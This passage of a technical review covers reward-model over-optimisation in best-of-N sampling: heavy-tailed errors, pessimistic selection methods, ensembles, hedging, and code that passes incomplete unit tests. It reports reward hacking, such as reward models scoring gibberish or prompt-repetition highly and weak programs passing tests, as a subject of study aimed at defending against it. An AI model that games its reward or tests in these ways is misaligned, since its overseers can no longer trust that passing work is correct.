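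When the true reward has an upper limit, best-of-N approaches the best possible answer if the errors are independent and normal, and returns to the average if they follow a power law. Gui and colleagues found that with Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off in between. In their simulations, t-distributed errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom made performance decline within 512 samples. With 30 degrees of freedom, performance was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually fall.

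### Searching real reward models for extreme scores

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia. They first had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

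Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high scores directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly replaces tokens in a text, guided by the gradient of the score. The best text they found scored only 2.24 on Starling. Llama was also extremely unlikely to write that text, with a log-probability of −1,340. Raising the text's probability to 1% would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average score. The same KL divergence would be enough to sample only from the best two answers in a million. The researchers concluded that the reward models were consistent with light-tailed error.

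They acknowledge that the search could miss extreme scores because it covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Later searches found serious mistakes in stronger models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes attacks on three leading reward models, one of which gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good reference answers. These results show that large errors exist, but they do not establish a heavy tail. Whether the tail is heavy also depends on how often the base model would write such texts, and the Starling example shows how much that frequency matters.

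Estimates of a tail from samples can be unreliable. A common measure is the tail index, which is zero for exponential-like tails and positive for power laws. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated it for the toxicity scores of text from four language models. Adding noise to one of the models appeared to raise its index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Apparent heavy tails, with indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, also disappeared when Zhou converted the scores from probabilities to log-odds. The original scores could not exceed 1, and their bunching near that limit had distorted the estimates.

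Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates stayed stable as the threshold for the tail changed. A slightly positive index would also be hard to detect, because the top 5% of 16,000 scores is only 800 scores, which gives a standard error of about 0.035 for an index near zero. Even an index of exactly zero would not rule out heavy tails, because lognormal errors have an index of zero but are heavy-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition.

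The tests also measured the tail of the proxy score, not the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely, because a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled by a heavy tail in the true reward.

### Heavy tails made on purpose

Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores with a KL penalty, and judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. As the Qwen model moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. Penalties that more strongly discourage making any single answer much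 more likely, a family that includes the chi-squared penalty, kept the two scores closer together.

The transformation never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it would have had no effect on best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning. If no score can exceed 10, producing the one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time adds at most 0.1 to the average score. But compressing the scores without changing their order leaves best-of-N with the same winner. Limits can also misspecify the reward where extreme outcomes are real. If a stock-trading system is trained on capped profits and losses, a large loss and a ruinous one get the same score once both exceed the cap.

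The term "heavy tail" has more than one meaning. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled scores to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many answers scored close to the maximum. They estimated tails for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each and found that they ranged from light to heavy. Because they used this definition, their results do not contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

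### When errors depend on the true reward

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward should not cause over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because answers with high errors may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy-tailed errors in the open reward models.

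Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed errors still keep search from finding very good answers. The true reward is normal with a variance of 1. Mediocre answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, yet a score of 8 is more than a billion times likelier to come from a mediocre answer than from an answer with a true reward of 8. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward goes to 0 as the score threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because mediocre answers with a true reward near 1 can reach a high score with a smaller error. Even so, no amount of search raises the average above 1.

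Other forms of dependence between the error and the true reward can do more damage, so the harm is not determined by the weight of the error's tail alone. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true rewards. Optimisation then drives the true reward to zero, its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

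Real reward models show this kind of dependence. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used six of them to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In about 71% of cases, wrong answers had a lower average score than correct ones but a wider spread. With normal scores, best-of-N then eventually fails, as in the earlier example of correct and wrong answers. Writing μ for an average and σ for a standard deviation, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

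N = exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²)]

The reported averages for one reward model, RAMO, on school mathematics give an N of about 20. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on harder problems, the averages give an N far too large to reach in practice. This helps explain why overall accuracy with the Skywork model rose from 33% at 32 samples to 39% at 8,192 and was still rising. But accuracy fell from 16% to 5% on the subset of problems where the researchers identified reward hacking.

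Gui and colleagues found that a Starling reward model with 7 billion parameters also failed on code. Its best-of-32 choices were correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random pick. Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed scores in a Starling model of the same size, but that result does not show whether the highest-scoring programs work.

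## Cautious selection among finished answers

One remedy for over-optimisation in best-of-N is to stop the search where the true reward peaks. Another is *pessimism*, which discounts a high score where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Grade-school mathematics is a convenient test for both because every problem has a known answer.

### When more answers lower accuracy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used small language models such as Mistral-7B to generate about 20,000 answers to each of roughly 1,000 short word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They then simulated best-of-N by drawing samples from these answers and choosing the winners with several general-purpose reward models.

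The smallest reward model, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), produced the same rise and fall as the gold-model experiments. At N = 8,192, its choices were correct less often than a random pick for all four base models in the published tables. The relative loss in accuracy ranged from 3% for Phi-3-Small to 12% for Mistral-7B. ARMO-RM, a better reward model with 8 billion parameters, raised accuracy by 6% for Phi-3-Small and 64% for Mistral-7B. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, ARMO-RM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong one, so a large enough search would always succeed.

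### How much search an error allows

Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error by ε², its mean squared error on the base model's answers. They compare best-of-N with a better policy, where a policy is a probability distribution over possible answers. The *regret* is the better policy's average true reward minus best-of-N's.

The *coverage coefficient*, C, measures how rarely the base model produces the better policy's answers. It is the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times likelier each answer is under that policy than under the base model. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, and the better policy returns only those correct answers, each correct answer becomes ten times likelier, so C = 10.

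If we leave out constants, logarithms and the range of the rewards, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + √N × ε

The term C/N accounts for good answers that the search never draws. Because the average ratio is C, at most a fraction C/N of the better policy's answers can be more than N times rarer under the base model. A search with N draws will often miss these answers.

The term √N × ε accounts for mistaken scores. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the mean squared error on the answers it selects is at most N × ε², and the typical error is at most √N × ε.

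For example, take C = 10 and ε = 0.01, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| N | Missed answers, C/N | Mistaken scores, √N × ε | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is lowest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), or about 160. At N = 10,000 it guarantees nothing, since no regret can exceed 1.

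Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest regret any selection method can guarantee is on the order of √C × ε, which is 0.03 here. They also prove that best-of-N cannot match this in general, even with the ideal N. Its best bound shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the attainable regret by the same factor, but best-of-N's bound by a factor of only 100.

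The gap mostly disappears when answers are either right or wrong. In the one-in-ten example, every correct answer becomes ten times more likely, so no good answer is much rarer than the others. The chance of missing every correct answer then falls exponentially with N, and the bound becomes roughly e^(−N/C) + √N × ε. Its minimum is about 0.08, at N = 50. Best-of-N should therefore be close to optimal on GSM8K with a well-chosen N.

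### A chi-squared penalty

In best-of-N, the single number N determines both how many good answers the search finds and how much it exposes itself to errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution of answers that maximises

average score − β × chi-squared divergence

The *chi-squared divergence* is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the base model's answers, where the ratio is how many times likelier the search makes each answer. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm has four steps:

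1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ for which max(score − λ, 0)/β averages 1 over those answers. This *normalising constant* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
3. Give each answer the weight max(score − λ, 0)/β. Answers below the cut-off get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score.
4. Go through a batch of answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. This is called *rejection sampling*.

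Suppose the base model's answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 equally often. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.65, and answers scoring 0.8 and 1.0 get weights of 1.5 and 3.5. With β = 0.4, the cut-off drops to 0.2.

| Score | Chance of selection, best-of-N with large N | β = 0.1 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | nearly 100% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.8 | nearly 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | nearly 0% | 0% | 20% |
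| 0.4 | nearly 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | nearly 0% | 0% | 0% |

These probabilities don't depend on N, the number of answers the system draws. A larger N only makes the estimate of the cut-off more accurate and the algorithm more likely to accept an answer. For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 1/β + 1, whereas best-of-N can raise it by a factor of up to N.

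The chi-squared divergence grows much more than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes far more likely, because it squares the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence takes the ratio's logarithm. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, a faulty answer with a score of 10,000 became 10,000 times likelier, yet the KL divergence was only 0.08 nats. The same answer contributes half of 10,000² × 0.000001, or about 50, to the chi-squared divergence.

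This protection also depends on the variance of the base model's scores. The average score can rise by at most √(2 × D × V), where D is the chi-squared divergence and V is that variance. In the example, V is about 100 and D is about 50, so the bound is about 100, which matches the rise that the faulty answer produces. If the scores follow a power law with infinite variance, a tiny chi-squared divergence can again produce a large rise. Huang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that scores have an upper limit.

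Rejection sampling also takes fewer draws with the chi-squared penalty than with a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score, so the number of draws needed can grow as e^(1/β), compared with 1/β for the chi-squared penalty. At β = 0.05, that is about 485 million draws instead of about 20.

The algorithm's regret is at most about

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β

The best β is ε/√C, which makes the three terms equal. In the running example, β is 0.003, each term is 0.03, and the algorithm needs a few hundred draws. The total is 0.09, compared with 0.19 for best-of-N, and the omitted constants could erase a difference that small. With ε = 0.0001, the total would be 0.0009, a tenth of best-of-N's 0.009.

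To set β by this formula, a developer has to know C and ε, and normally knows neither. Huang and colleagues instead tried many values of β on problems with known answers. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a random pick, so a 10% rise from 50% would give 55%. Best-of-N uses all 8,192 answers, while the pessimistic algorithm uses its best β.

| Base model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
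|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |

With OASST, pessimism prevented the loss but improved little on a random pick. For the two Phi models, the gain was smaller than the standard error. With ARMO-RM, pessimism did worse than best-of-N, most clearly for Mistral-7B. A very small β makes the algorithm behave like best-of-N, so this shortfall probably depends on which β values the researchers tried.

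The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a large value. When they also chose N well, the two methods performed similarly, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers. A small test on open-ended questions, where the theory allows more improvement, was too noisy to show which method was better.

Accuracy rarely fell as N grew. It did dip slightly with a small β and few candidates, because the algorithm sometimes accepted none of them and the researchers' program then fell back on best-of-N. The theory guarantees only a minimum level of performance, so an algorithm that starts above that level can still decline towards it.

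### Average reward or win rate

Best-of-N looks better when success is measured by *win rate*, the chance that the selected answer beats a random answer from the base model, rather than by average true reward (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). Block also co-wrote the 2025 analysis.

Sriraman and Block also replace the mean squared error with the *pairwise error*, which is how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two base-model answers is better. Multiplying every score by ten can greatly increase the mean squared error, even though it leaves best-of-N's choices unchanged. The pairwise error is also closer to how developers usually train reward models.

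A proxy can have a low pairwise error and a high squared error, or the reverse. If it ranks every answer correctly but scores them on the wrong scale, it has no pairwise error but may have a huge squared error. If many answers are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors can reverse a large share of comparisons while the squared error stays near zero.

Finally, they replace the coverage coefficient with the *E_M-divergence*. This is the part of the better policy's probability that a search cannot reproduce if it can make each answer at most M times more likely. In the one-in-ten example, the divergence is zero once M reaches 10.

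Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Leaving out constants, its regret in win rate is at most

(M + N) × pairwise error + E_M + e^(−N/M)

for any M. With M = 10 and a pairwise error of 0.001, the bound is 0.07 at N = 50. At N = 10,000 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so over-optimisation remains possible.

The conclusion changes because win rate limits how much a single mistake counts. Best-of-N's weakness in the 2025 analysis came from rare answers whose true rewards differ greatly from their scores. In a win-rate comparison, a terrible answer and a slightly worse one both count as one loss. A medical chatbot that gives a slightly better answer 99 times out of 100 and a lethal one the other time could have a win rate of 99%. Win rate is therefore better suited to comparing writing assistants than to tasks where rare failures do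 serious harm. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a good average reward.

On right-or-wrong tasks, accuracy and win rate are equivalent measures of success, because a rise of 10 percentage points in accuracy raises the win rate by 5 points. The new result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal on GSM8K.

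To stop performance from falling as N grows, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top N/M answers. With M = 16, a system that draws 1,600 answers returns one of the 100 highest-scoring. No answer becomes more than about 16 times as likely as in a single draw, and the method requires only the ranking of the scores. They prove that the chi-squared method can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor, measured by win rate, even with the best β.

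Extra sampling helps little once M is fixed. In the earlier normal example, best-of-16 had an average true reward of 1.25. Choosing at random from the top sixteenth of a very large sample would raise this only to 1.39, while best-of-1,000 reached 2.29. Choosing M too cautiously therefore loses much of the benefit of a good reward model.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and ordinary reward models are too inaccurate for the guarantees to be informative. Raychev and colleagues' story judges disagreed with the gold model on about a fifth of test pairs. If the pairwise error were that high, the bound would already exceed 1 at N = 5. Best-of-N often works at much larger N because real errors are less damaging than the worst case. The paper has no experiments measuring how much the new selection rule helps in practice.

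### Ensembles of reward models

Limiting how much more likely an answer may become treats all rare answers alike. An older approach tries to identify which answers have unreliable scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. When the models disagree about an answer, its score depends partly on chance.

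They combined the five scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose one answer gets 7 from every model and another gets 10, 10, 10, 9 and 2. The averages are 7 and 8.2, so averaging favours the second answer. The lowest scores are 7 and 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives 7 and 3.3. Both cautious rules choose the first answer, on which the models agree.

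Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with these ensembles, using reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With accurate training labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, the improvement reached about 75%. Averaging still over-optimised in that case, but the two cautious rules did not.

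In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the remaining decline with little loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

The experiment was well suited to ensembles because random label errors affect each training run somewhat differently, so the resulting mistakes show up as disagreement among the five models. Misspecification may not cause disagreement, because all five may learn the same mistake, such as overrating long answers.

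Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles outperformed single reward models in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but several kinds of exploitation survived because every member made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining each member separately takes much more compute.

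Later researchers looked for ways to reduce the memory and computation that an ensemble requires. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, such as sharing most of the network between ensemble members, training only small add-on components for each member, or averaging the parameters of several models into one.

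Researchers still use ensembles. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several generative reward models at inference time and calibrate the weight of each. In their experiments, calibration made the system more robust to reward hacking while preserving its performance.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper by Yu, Wu and Block, also uses one reward model to find unreliable scores. Its method, called *caution*, takes a bonus used in reinforcement learning and turns it into a penalty. Some game-playing systems receive this bonus for visiting situations that a small network predicts badly, because bad predictions suggest that the situation is new.

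The researchers train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers from one of its layers. They train it on ordinary answers from the base model. The squared distance between the predicted and actual lists measures how unfamiliar a new answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this distance from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers but no human judgements.

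The paper criticises Huang and colleagues' penalty as too conservative because it discourages every large departure from the base model's distribution, including departures towards genuinely better answers. Caution is meant to penalise only answers that are atypical for the reward model. The results with ARMO-RM support this criticism, since the chi-squared penalty lost some of best-of-N's gains there. However, the main experiments don't compare the two methods directly, so they do not establish that caution is better.

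The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model, OASST as the reward model and up to N = 512 answers per problem. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K and also tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and the mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
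|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at N = 512 and raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points. In the paper's table, accuracy with caution falls 1.5 points from its peak by N = 512, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with N. The paper's headline relative gain of 15.5% compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the relative gain is about 13%.

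More surprisingly, caution alone (the last column) beat the combination on both unfamiliar tests, even though it ignores the reward model's score and returns the most familiar-looking answer. OASST's scores were apparently so misleading on those tests that any use of them made the results worse.

One GSM8K problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's loads of laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the answer is 100 pounds. Of 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the highest score to a long, step-by-step solution that halved the wrong number, arrived at 50 and didn't put the final answer in the required format. Caution moved this solution from 1st place to 996th. On another problem, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to 1st.

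Cautious selection penalizes unusual answers but does not check their arithmetic. Here, the unusual format may have been the main reason for the penalty. The same method would miss a wrong answer in a familiar style and might penalize a correct but original solution. Caution therefore helps most with extremal effects and least with a misspecified proxy that also misjudges ordinary answers.

The method needs a good predictor, but the most accurate ones led to slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K because they could also reconstruct the representations of strange answers. Replacing the reward model's representation with the output of a random network worked much less well. Its accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same tests.

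### Hedging with known rewards

If developers can measure the true reward of a sample of answers, they can look directly for the best amount of search. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this *hedging* in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses answers with both proxy scores and true rewards to find the setting at which further optimisation stops raising the average true reward. The true rewards may come from a stronger but more expensive judge, which developers then need only once, to score the sample.

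HedgeTune can tune N itself or the settings of two softer selection rules. *Soft best-of-N* draws N answers and selects each with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so it picks at random when λ = 0 and becomes ordinary best-of-N when λ is very large. λ is best set where a higher proxy rank among the selected answers no longer goes with a higher true reward. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its average score is very close to the highest possible for a given KL divergence.

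Khalaf and colleagues justify the search for a single best setting with a theorem about best-of-N and similar methods. It states that, as the setting increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose an answer is correct if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. A random pick is then correct 40% of the time, best-of-3 61%, best-of-30 only 7%, and best-of-10,000 almost always, so the average true reward has more than one turning point.

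The single peak is guaranteed if true reward rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases. This condition may be common, but when it fails, an algorithm that looks for one turning point could stop at the wrong one. Testing a range of values is safer, and Khalaf and colleagues note that trial and error can also find a good setting.

In one experiment, they drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for its top 5% of scores. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best λ had an average true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They then used small reward models trained on a gold model's labels, as Coste and colleagues had done. Where over-optimisation occurred, all three selection rules could keep the true reward at its peak. Where selecting by the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, the best setting was to pick an answer at random.

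Hedging mainly avoids the decline after the peak and does little to raise the peak itself.

### What each method must be tuned on

Nobody has run all these methods on the same problems, but best-of-N with the best possible N provides a common point of comparison.

| Method | Compared with best-of-N at a large N | Compared with best-of-N at its best N | What developers must train or tune |
|---|---|---|---|
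| Hedging | Avoids the decline | About equal | N, λ or the average number of draws, using known true rewards |
| Chi-squared penalty | Avoids most of the decline with OASST, but loses some gains with ARMO-RM | About equal on right-or-wrong tasks | β, using known true rewards |
| Random choice from the top N/M | Avoids the decline in theory | About equal in theory | M, using known true rewards |
| Caution | 9.6 points better on GSM8K | 3.3 points better on GSM8K | A predictor, using unlabelled answers, and the weight of its penalty |
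| Ensemble of five | 30% to 75% higher gold score | No direct figure | Five reward models and, for one rule, the weight of the variance penalty |

Only caution clearly raised peak accuracy on GSM8K, and it did so with one base model and a weak reward model. The most direct alternative to caution is a better reward model. With ARMO-RM, plain best-of-8,192 raised Llama-3-3B's accuracy by 30%, while the chi-squared penalty with OASST raised it by 5%.

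Most of the methods need some answers with known true rewards for tuning, and these are easy to get on GSM8K but hard to get for open-ended questions. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble is an exception, since it has no penalty to tune. Caution's penalty worked well on GSM8K over a fairly wide range of weights. At N = 512, accuracy was 80.2% when the penalty had 60% of the total weight and 81.0% when it had 80%, compared with 71.2% for the reward model alone in the same set of tests.

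The best setting can differ between tasks, however. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model's score altogether worked best.

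## Computer code accepted by incomplete tests

Code does not need a learned reward model, because developers can run a program and see what it does. A *unit test* runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected output. A set of unit tests serves as a pass/fail verifier, and the simplest way to search with one is *resampling*, in which the model writes programs until one passes. But no practical set of tests covers every input, so a program can pass and still be wrong. This error is misspecification, so running the same tests again does not help.

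### Checking passes with fuller tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether resampling lets a weak model match a strong one. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, with the original human-written tests as the verifier. They took the true reward from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests. The models ranged from older ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen to Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command family and GPT-4o. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, because the extended tests were probably at fault.

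The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the extended tests. One task asked for only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen also converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

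With unlimited attempts, a model should eventually find a program that passes the tests for almost every task. Its final accuracy is then the share of its passing programs that are correct, averaged over the tasks. For many of the weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would let them match it.

### How much a pass proves

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct. Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong program passes, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct program fails. Out of many attempts, a share p(1 − b) are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)a are wrong and pass. Therefore

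chance that a passing program is correct = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, so a = 0.05 and b = 0. On an easy problem with p = 0.5, a passing program is correct with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%. On a hard problem with p = 0.01, the probability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%. In both cases, passing multiplies the odds of correctness by (1 − b)/a = 20, so even odds become 20 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 20 to 99.

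Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem before language models wrote code. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe Long and Rinard's analysis of two early repair systems. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a system accepted an early passing patch, searching a larger space of patches led to fewer correct repairs.

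The false-positive rate, a, also depends on which model wrote the program. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass. A stronger model's passing programs can still be more likely to be correct, because the share of its programs that are correct, p, is also higher. For example, 69% of passing programs are correct when p = 0.1 and a = 0.05, compared with 96% when p = 0.8 and a = 0.15.

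Iyengar also gives the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N attempts:

success = T × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here T is the chance that a passing program is correct, from the formula above, and s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a is the chance that any one attempt passes. On the hard problem, going from one attempt to 100 raises the chance of returning a correct program from 1% to almost 17%, and the chance of returning a wrong one from 5% to 83%. The chance of success therefore rises towards a ceiling. It does not fall again, as it can in best-of-N with a reward model, because a pass/fail verifier gives all passing programs the same score.

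### Late passes

T does not depend on the number of attempts. If we know p for a problem, a pass on the hundredth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first. In a mixed set of problems, however, the easy ones pass early, so the hard ones remain for later attempts.

Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, with the same values as before. On the first attempt, 90% of passes come from easy problems, and 87% of passing programs are correct. After ten failed attempts, fewer than one in a thousand easy problems remain, compared with 54% of the hard ones. Only 18% of the programs that pass on the eleventh attempt are correct.

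Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They rejected 28% when the first accepted solution to a problem came on the second attempt, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. Rao and colleagues describe many of these errors as lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. The percentages therefore may not apply to code, though the same selection effect does. Rechecks by two language models showed the same trend but found far fewer errors, rejecting 24% and 13% of the solutions first accepted on the fifth to eighth attempt.

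Solutions that pass the tests only after many attempts can also end up in training data. Rao and colleagues trained models on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. When they allowed 16 attempts per problem instead of two, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 21.7% to 20.7%, but the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 56.7% to 57.8%. The harm from extra false positives therefore does not always outweigh the benefit of more training examples.

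### The best number of attempts

A wrong program that passes its tests can be worse than no program, because someone may use it. Stroebl and colleagues valued a correct program at 1, no program at 0, and a wrong program at −c, where c is the *cost-benefit ratio*. They treated computing as free. At c = 4, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. When c was high enough, the best number was zero.

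If a correct program is worth 1 and an incorrect one is worth −c, a program that passes the tests has a positive expected value only if T − (1 − T)c > 0, or T > c/(1 + c), where T is the probability that it is correct. At c = 4, this probability must be above 80%. As the attempts continue and the easy problems drop out, T falls below the threshold, and giving up is then the better choice.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs and every correct one. These values give:

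| Attempt | Tasks still without a pass | Chance that a pass on this attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% |

If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one (c = 1), the threshold is 50% and the user should stop after two attempts. At c = 4 the user should stop after one. At c = 8 the threshold is 89%, so even the first attempt is not worth making.

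Limiting the number of attempts makes sense only if the cost c is high enough. In this simple model, the chance in the last column levels off at 37%, so another attempt is always worthwhile when c is below about 0.6. If the language model can never solve some of the tasks, that chance eventually falls to zero, and there is a limit at any cost. The best number of attempts also varied between real models. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

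### How good the tests are now

Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and assumed that these never reject a correct program. More recent evidence shows that tests for larger projects both accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. About 20% of the 30 best coding agents' patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

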